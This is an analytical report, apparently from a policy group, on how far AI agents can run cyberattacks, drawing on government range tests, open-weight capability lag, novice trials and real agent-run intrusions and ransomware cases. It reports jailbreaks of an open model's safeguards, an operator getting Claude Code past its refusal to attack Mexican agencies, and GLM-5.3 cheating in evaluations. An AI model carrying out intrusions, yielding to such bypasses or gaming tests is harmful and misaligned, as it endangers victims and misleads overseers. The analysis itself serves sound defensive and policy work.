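Results began to change within weeks. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts. On the simple formula, 60% success over 32 steps requires each step to work more than 98% of the time. The later version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with a foothold inside.

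AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Both succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could hardly measure their limits.

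On December 1 AISI published a much harder test, the Zero Energy range, which imitates the internal network of a company doing sensitive research. The testers did not deliberately leave a weak route open. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models took over the target in every run that finished, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. They had no human help, and their cyber safeguards were disabled. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate under the same conditions were below about 78%.

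The agents received only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. The February finding is therefore out of date for the best models, at least when nobody is actively defending the network.

That qualification matters because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, responding to the attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off a standard Windows protection, the software lacked the latest patches, and a configuration error gave the agents better access to internal services than AISI intended. The agents also only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network, without finding anything to steal or keeping their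 access for a week.

Other differences could have made the task harder. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users or cloud services. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this left the agents less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum because better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide might improve performance.

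A perfect score on one network does not mean that the same agent could enter any network an operator might choose. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems of varying difficulty. That was up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed more than half of them.

### What still limits scale

Humans did none of the work on Zero Energy, so the operator's time did not limit how many intrusions could run at once. The next constraint is money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

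At the median price, attacking a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000. If only one attempt in twenty succeeded against real companies, each success would cost about $3,400 in model use. The price is also falling, since the median for the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was $429. These sums are far less than the $1.5–2.5 million that GTG-50020 sought for the data from one earlier victim. Rob T. Lee was right that a swarm of agents costs more to run than a botnet of hijacked devices, but that expense mainly protects people and organisations with little to steal and would not deter a gang that extorts large companies.

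Lower costs also ease the older problem of finding victims worth attacking. Suppose that one potential target in 10,000 would be profitable, and that an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover costs. Herley showed that the attacker then needs a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few signs are that informative, so most vulnerable people escape attack. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth, one success in 200 is enough, and the sign needs to be only about 50 times as common. Anthropic expects attackers to take on targets that used to be marginal and to give each one less attention.

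Access to a capable model is a stronger constraint, at least for now. AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that apply to public users, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the experiment. Open-weight models have no such barrier, but they are weaker. In July 2026 AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it between March and June 2027. An operator who does not want to wait can try to get around a provider's controls, for instance by using stolen access keys.

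Turning a break-in into money is probably the hardest limit for criminals to overcome, so breaking into ten times as many companies won't necessarily earn them ten times as much. Herley observed that stealing bank passwords was easy compared with using them, because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves needed "money mules" to receive the stolen funds and send them on in an irreversible form, and each mule was useful only once or twice. One botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. In attacks on companies, the equivalent work is negotiating a ransom or finding a buyer for the data. Agents may speed this up too, but Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in it, as they were in choosing targets and reviewing results.

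This limit does not apply to every attacker. A spy wants the information itself, and in GTG-1002 agents even sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Someone who only wants to destroy systems needs neither a buyer nor a way to move money. The limit therefore least affects the attackers who could do the most damage.

Parallel agents also tend to fail together, because they usually share a model and scaffolding, and often an account. Suppose an operator attacks 100 companies, each with a 20% chance of being breached. If the outcomes are independent, the operator will usually breach close to 20. If every attack depends on the same flaw, the average is still 20, but the operator might breach all 100 or none. GTG-50020 faced this risk because it repeated one method against thirty companies. Every intrusion can stop at once if the flaw is patched or the provider closes the shared account.

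Shared failure makes large campaigns fragile, but it also makes the worst case worse for defenders, since one flaw in widely used software could let an attacker into all 100 companies on the same day. An estimate based on the average campaign would leave out that possibility.

### Whether the advantage to attackers lasts

Defenders can use agents too, and the balance between the two sides may change as both use more of them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) modeled invasions and cyberattacks and found that when both sides invest more, the increase tends to help attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high.

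The same tools for finding software flaws could make the internet more dangerous for some years and safer afterwards, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and that defenders repair every flaw they find. The chance that attackers find a flaw defenders have missed is then *p*(1 − *p*). When both sides search only a little and *p* is 10%, that chance is 9%. It rises to 25% when *p* is 50%, then falls back to 9% when *p* is 90%, because defenders have by then repaired 90% of the flaws.

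The improvement depends on defenders installing the patches. If organisations install only half of them in time, the attackers' chance becomes *p*(1 − *p*/2), which is about 38% when *p* is 50% and about 50% when *p* is 90%. Their chance then keeps rising as both sides get better at searching, so the later phase that favours defenders never arrives.

Finding flaws is already fast. According to Alexander Martin, NCSC head Richard Horne planned to tell an audience in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Installing the fixes is slower, and the NCSC's Dave Chismon has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin noted that agents exploited no new weaknesses in the attacks that led the NCSC to report a marked rise.

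## Checking whether public hacking tools still make AI help matter little

The argument from public tools assumes that AI help only replaces what attackers already have. If an attacker can download today what a model would provide, refusing inconveniences honest users without hindering the attacker. Whether that is still true depends on what the model provides and what else the attacker can get.

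### Marginal risk

The argument that public hacking tools make AI help matter little rests on the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compared the misuse of open-weight models with the misuse already possible using closed models or older technology, such as web search. A company deciding what its hosted model may answer has to make the same kind of comparison.

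Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without the model, and describes the defences that exist without it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes attackers already have. The same model may help attackers much more than a search engine does, but no more than a rival's model does. If every developer uses the others' models as its baseline, each can conclude that its own restrictions are pointless, and no developer restricts its models.

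Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes, and Metasploit, a free kit for penetration testing. The researchers knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Their judgement concerned the models of early 2024 and covered only the search for flaws, not agents that carry out intrusions.

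The paper also gave no reason to treat biology more strictly. The researchers compared flaw-finding in detail only with fake intimate images, for which they found considerable marginal risk. They reviewed biology more briefly, and criticised a study of biological misuse and a study of hacking for not comparing the model with what people could already find online. They also cited two experiments in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. In 2024, therefore, the objection that everything was already public applied to both fields. The evidence on biology changed in 2025, when Anthropic made the missing comparison and found some uplift.

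### What public tools leave to the attacker

Public tools cover much of an attack. Exploit collections hold working code for known flaws, scanners find machines that have those flaws, and testing kits package such tools together. Patient attackers can attack many targets without new methods. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* gives the example of Operation HookedWing, which targeted more than 500 organisations in four years with tactics that barely changed.

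Public hacking tools don't provide the judgement needed to combine them into an operation. Agents can provide it while using the same free tools, as they largely did in GTG-1002. The tools and the AI help then make each other more useful to an attacker.

Suppose an operator completes 4 intrusions a month with public tools alone and 20 with a hosted agent that runs those same tools. The agent adds 16 intrusions a month, although every tool it uses was already free. If the operator could have completed 12 with a free agent, the hosted agent adds only 8. Once a free agent also allows 20, the hosted one adds nothing. People can therefore agree on all the facts about public tools and still disagree about marginal risk, because they may be subtracting different baselines.

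Public tools have a weakness, because defenders can also download them and learn to detect them, but agents may remove it. Anthropic investigated a suspected Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, reworked the malware until they no longer did. That malware was largely the group's own, but an agent could presumably do the same with a public tool, which would make defenders' knowledge of the tool less useful.

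### Free agent frameworks

Supporters of the public-tools reason can reply that the missing judgement is also becoming public, because part of it lies in the scaffolding. Anthropic says that free agent frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding used in the state-linked campaign it described in November 2025. It has since found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

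Such frameworks have multiplied quickly. The security company Hadrian, cited by Built In, counted 70 open-source AI tools for penetration testing in March 2026 and fewer than five from before GPT-4's release in 2023. Many of the 70 may be poor, but attackers are using some tools of this kind. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

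Good scaffolding can partly make up for a weaker model. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, cites work by the security engineer Niels Provos, who built scaffolding around commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and replicated findings from stronger models such as Mythos. But scaffolding does nothing without a model, and the two Claude models run on servers where a provider can cut off access. An agent that no company controls needs an open-weight model as well as scaffolding.

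### How far open-weight models lag

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had advanced so far that arguing about access to Mythos no longer made sense. Later measurements suggest that his claim was premature, though perhaps by only a few months.

On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch scored models on an index of cyber ability, took the highest-scoring open-weight model, and looked up when the best closed models had the same score. That model was GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, and it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

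In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI used individual tests instead of an index. It gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and tended to stall around step 11. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but that it was less capable than public closed models such as Opus 4.8.

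| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated 32-step attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |

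The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings. Cyber ability may spread more slowly than general ability, but the dates and methods differ too much to be sure.

The lag also depends on the date it is counted from, because it is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare today's best open-weight model with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from October gives March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August instead would make the lag only four or five months, close to AISI's lower figure.

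Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a lag of six to seven months means about a threefold difference (2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or 2.8 to 3.4).

Attackers who accept the weaker model face few other obstacles. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. Developers also cannot recall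 a model once people have downloaded it.

### What half a year buys defenders

If a developer restricts a model and a comparable open-weight model appears six and a half months later, defenders get a head start of about 200 days. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic gave a head start for defenders as one purpose of Mythos Preview's limited release. The head start protects a system from a given flaw only if defenders can find it, write a fix and install the fix within that time.

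Suppose finding a flaw takes 30 days and fixing it takes 60, leaving 110 days of the delay. A browser maker that ships the fix through automatic updates 19 days later has almost three months to spare. A company that takes 90 days to install the fix has about three weeks to spare. A hospital device that gets maintenance once a year has only a 30% chance of getting it within the 110 days. The same delay therefore helps people who use browsers much more than people who depend on old equipment.

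Defenders made mixed use of the head start from Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But Aspen Digital notes that only 75 flaws had patches by May 22, 45 days after the launch, and that several software maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The two figures may not cover the same set of flaws, so they do not give a repair rate. Still, at that pace, only about 330 flaws would be patched in 200 days. Repairs have since sped up, judging by the NCSC's later figure of more than a thousand Linux patches in a month. If maintainers cannot keep up, though, a longer delay mostly adds to the list of unrepaired flaws.

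Delay also does not help against an attack that open-weight models can already carry out. The best example is exploiting flaws that have just been patched. Attackers can learn what the flaw was from the patch and use it against everyone who has not installed it. This used to be slow, specialised work. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

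In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster models could turn patches into working exploits. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches, the first in under an hour, and eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows, at about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, a public model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, built two for Firefox and none for Windows. The tests simplified real attacks in two ways: the Firefox exploits ran against only one component of the browser, and the Windows exploits would help only an attacker who already had limited access to the machine. Even so, in June, restricting Mythos Preview denied the public a real ability to exploit patched flaws.

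By the end of October an open-weight model had a similar ability. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. Refusals by Anthropic or OpenAI would not stop someone from repeating this. Shipping fixes sooner after publishing them would help more, and Mozilla has already moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

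### Flaws nobody has found yet

Public tools were least able to replace AI help in finding and exploiting zero-days. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, video software that researchers had tested unusually thoroughly with fuzzers. The flaw was not severe, but it is good evidence that free tools did not already provide the same help.

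Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in exploitation. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn flaws in an older version of Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never got beyond the third of five levels of severity. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into usable pieces of an attack and combine those pieces into a complete one.

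The 181 exploits ran in a test setup without some of the browser's usual protections, so they would not all have worked on an ordinary user's computer. Outsiders could check little of the wider claim at first, because over 99% of the flaws were unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Cost was a small barrier, since a thousand attempts on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

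These results made a strong case for restriction in April 2026, but the ability soon became public. That month, the security executive Alex Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that open-weight models would catch up in finding flaws in about six months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. According to Axios, Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. In Z.ai's own tests of exploit-building, GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

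Comparable test scores may overstate how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model had some success with multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate evaluations. The best closed models have also improved since April, so they can probably find flaws that GLM-5.3 cannot.

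### Known flaws, orchestration and new flaws

The argument that AI help matters little because public hacking tools already exist mostly holds for known flaws. It was always sound for old flaws with published exploits. It failed for freshly patched flaws in the spring, when Mythos Preview could do much more than any public model, but it has regained much of its force now that GLM-5.3 is public. This is bad for defenders, because attackers can get the help elsewhere and the attacks themselves have become easier.

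AI help with orchestrating attacks matters despite public hacking tools, because scanners and exploit collections never supplied the judgement that agents now provide. Free agents make restrictions on hosted ones less effective, since agent frameworks are already public. But the free models that run them are about half a year behind the strongest hosted models, and limited evidence suggests that they lag most on long attacks. Restricting the strongest hosted agents therefore still denies attackers some capability. This helps most where defenders can use the extra time, and does little for systems that rarely get updates.

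The argument that public hacking tools make AI help matter little fails for new flaws whenever a closed model can find or exploit flaws that no open-weight model can. It begins to apply again as open-weight models catch up, so developers need to compare closed and open-weight models after each major open-weight release, separately for finding flaws and for exploiting them. Anthropic's rule of blocking only the flaw-finding that other widely available models cannot match follows this logic, as long as the company keeps its list of those models up to date.

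## Checking whether attacks still need skilled people

The beginners DFRLab tested in 2023 could get commands from a chatbot but had trouble telling when its answers were wrong. People who say attacks need skill usually have this kind of gap in mind. But "skill" covers several abilities, and an agent can replace some without replacing the rest.

A criminal attack on a company involves at least six tasks. Somebody has to choose a worthwhile target, get access to its systems, do the technical work inside, judge whether the results are what they seem, keep the attack hidden for long enough and collect the money. Spies and saboteurs don't need to collect money.

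If agents replaced only some of these abilities, many more people could become able to carry out attacks, even though attacks would still require skill. Suppose one person in ten has each ability, and having one doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Only one person in a million would then have all six. If agents supplied three, one person in a thousand would have the other three. The real increase would be smaller, because these abilities tend to go together and criminals can hire help.

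### Trials with novices

Few researchers have tested whether AI lets untrained people complete an attack. The research institute RAND ran the best trial so far, commissioned by AISI and described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 participants three simulated attacks to complete. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

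Most of the trial's results were not statistically significant, so these differences may be due to chance. A trial of this size could also miss a real effect. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of each group finished, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 22 percentage points about one time in twenty. The trial gives no good evidence that AI made novices dangerous in 2025, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped them moderately.

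AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Refusals hindered participants with AI. Half of them were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

Participants in that trial used AI as a chatbot, so they had to carry out its advice themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had eight hours, while the agent solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process froze.

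This second experiment tested agents, not novices. As in most hacking contests, nobody was defending the systems, and the agents found out at once whether an answer was right. Someone attacking a real company gets no such confirmation. In one case, a model used progress left behind by a different model, which saved it time and money. Even so, anyone who could install Claude Code could now delegate the technical work that nearly all the participants had failed at.

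*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 5.2% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Early results in cyber look similar, but a hacking agent can now do the technical work itself, while a novice in a laboratory still has to do it by hand.

An operator can also improve an agent's performance by paying for more tokens, which takes no particular technical ability. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its results on simulated networks by up to 59%.

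Skilled people may still get more out of agents than novices do. Hack The Box, a security-training company, compared 120 teams using agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that the teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled teams had weaker results. The two groups may have differed in ways other than AI use, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

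RAND's figures weakly suggest that novices gain more from AI, while Hack The Box's suggest that experts do. Both could be right, because AI can bring novices up to a level that experts have already reached on easy tasks, while hard tasks may need an expert to keep the agent on course. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) fits the explanation for hard tasks. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the model made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the model did per instruction. Those sessions were ordinary coding, so the pattern may not carry over to attacks.

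### What 832 banned accounts show

Trials leave out real attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose records were detailed enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, the standard industry catalogue of attack techniques. They scored each account holder's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

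The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in it. Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones.

That conclusion is about risk scores, and a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, to catch dangerous behaviour early. A person who writes working malware with Claude and never uses it would score zero under multiplication, but here gets points for intent and for the model's contribution. An inexperienced user who produces something dangerous by accident also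 gets points. The rise from 33% to 56% could therefore have happened without any increase in successful break-ins. Guru and colleagues also say that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The low correlation could have other causes. Anthropic judged people's skill from what it could see of their activity, and errors in such ratings make a relationship look weaker than it is. The choice of accounts could have the same effect. If Anthropic mostly notices people who seem skilled or dangerous, its sample will include too few people who are neither, and skill and danger will look less connected than they are among attackers in general.

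Most of these people were using AI to prepare for an attack. About 69% wanted help developing tools, usually malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The rest may never have got inside a network, or they may have moved through one by hand or with another company's model. The correlation of 0.28 therefore mainly describes people preparing for an attack, and it is weak evidence about whether an unskilled person can finish one.

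In the second half of the period, more people of low and moderate skill used Claude in live operations. This is the study's best evidence that the need for skill is falling, although Guru and colleagues do not report how many of those operations succeeded.

The study's results also suggest that some of the skill has moved into scaffolding. GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, got the maximum score of 100 while using about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because of its scaffolding. Building that took expertise in 2025, but free frameworks now largely reproduce it.

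### Who did what in four attacks

Individual cases show more about the division of work between people and agents, though usually less about how skilled the people were.

The security company Sysdig described a June 2026 attack as the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent, and named the attacker JadePuffer. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent broke into an exposed server, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate production server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and wrote a ransom note. The agent ran more than 600 pieces of code during the attack, and once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. Clark argued that the skill needed for ransomware had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent".

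People did more than that phrase suggests. Clark told the news site CyberScoop that somebody had chosen the victim and set up the servers for controlling the attack and receiving stolen data. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with credentials that it had not found during the attack. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* cites this as a sign that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in, but Clark's report describes their origin as unknown. Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions to the agent, so the operator may have been a beginner who typed a few sentences or an expert who spent weeks preparing.

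Human and machine work were more closely mixed in an attack on British schools by an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware group. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu inferred from the timing of commands which work was done by a person and which by a model. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or rewrote the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. One would expect this pattern if a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

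Baciu's inference is reasonable, but Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands back and forth. The affiliate already belonged to a criminal business with its own ransomware, so the case is poor evidence that beginners can do the same.

One attacker, or perhaps a few, broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) puts the number of stolen citizen records at 195 million. Reports differ on how many people were involved, although they all rely on the same investigators at Gambit Security. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of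 millions of Mexican government* mentions a small group. Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands in the attack.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, treats this attack as the work of one capable operator who directed every stage. But Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* cites Curtis Simpson of Gambit, who said the AI had produced thousands of reports on which internal systems the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. A person can approve every step of an attack while an agent works out most of them, so directing an attack may take less expertise than it seems to. The operator did need some skill in handling the models. Claude Code refused at first, and the operator took 40 minutes to get from that refusal to live attacks.

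GTG-10007 is an espionage operation whose Chinese-speaking members targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in a school of computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group's agents looked for new flaws in security products and network equipment, even while the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a leading security product. The operators mostly built the workflows, used their results, and joined in during intrusions.

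CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes this as two undergraduates running an exploit factory, which understates the operators' qualifications and omits the rest of the team. Still, finding zero-days in security products used to be work for experienced specialists. The case suggests that people early in a security career can now do it with agents, but it provides no evidence about people with no training.

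### Which abilities agents have replaced

Agents have replaced skilled people most in the technical execution of attacks. RAND's second experiment, JadePuffer and AISI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra all show agents carrying out long sequences of technical work without expert guidance. The main doubt is whether agents can do the same on networks with active defenders, which none of the laboratory tests included.

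Attackers can now get access more easily, but they still often need something, such as a password, that an agent did not obtain. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing messages written by AI as on traditional ones, so an attacker no longer needs to write well in the victim's language. Most intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report began with compromised credentials, which some affiliates collected in bulk. Buying or collecting passwords takes less skill than finding a new flaw, but JadePuffer could not have reached its main target in the same way without credentials from elsewhere.

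People still choose most targets, which may reflect what attackers want more than what agents can do. A spy has a list of ministries and a criminal has a sense of who can pay, so neither has much reason to let a model choose. GTG-10007 did automate part of the choice, with each round of scanning adding targets for the next within limits the operators had set.

Agents' ability to judge results is harder to assess, because they are good at noticing some mistakes and poor at noticing others. JadePuffer's agent quickly corrected steps that visibly failed. But it generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The encryption worked, so nothing in the attack would have revealed this mistake. A beginner might have missed a problem that a competent extortionist would have seen.

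CSIS describes the same weakness in earlier AI-written malware. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, shared encryption flaws because both relied on templates from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Less skilled operators often could not recognise such errors. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports a related result for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. With AI, novices understood the code as well as experts did, but people still needed knowledge of the field to check the model's answers. Looking for security flaws was the worst use of AI in that study, because false alarms damaged both trust and performance. The study used 2025 models, and newer ones find real flaws far more reliably.

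Some attackers don't need to judge results closely. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates very often may not have understood the systems they were attacking. They gave agents a general goal, such as making use of a stolen password, and let them keep trying. This works when a failed attempt has few consequences and the attacker has many other victims, but it works badly against a single valuable target where a mistake would alert the defenders.

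Staying hidden still seems to depend heavily on the operator. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group whose agents reworked its malware to avoid detection, already had a custom toolkit and professional habits. Other operators were careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed an attack server's address and several credentials. The 3AM attacker linked the schools' separate account systems, which suits a model because it takes a lot of trial and error, but Baciu points out that such links are rare and that defenders can easily set an alert for them. JadePuffer's agent wrote comments in its code explaining its aims.

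These examples probably make attackers look clumsier than they are, since the public only hears about detected attacks. They still show that an agent can be technically capable without being stealthy, and that an operator who doesn't know what defenders watch for may not think to ask for stealth.

JadePuffer also shows that a technically successful attack can fail to make money. Besides losing the key, the agent put a Bitcoin address in the ransom note that also appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation. Clark could not establish whether the agent had copied the address from its training data or the operator controlled it. If the agent copied it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The wallet is in use and has received about 46 bitcoin.

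The ShinyHunters affiliates, by contrast, had several ways of making money, including extortion, resale of access and an online shop for stolen payment cards. Agents may have helped build some of this, but the affiliates also needed customers and a credible threat. An attacker who only wants to destroy data needs neither, and a lost key would make no difference. In July 2026, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a second JadePuffer campaign, this time with a program built to destroy AI model files.

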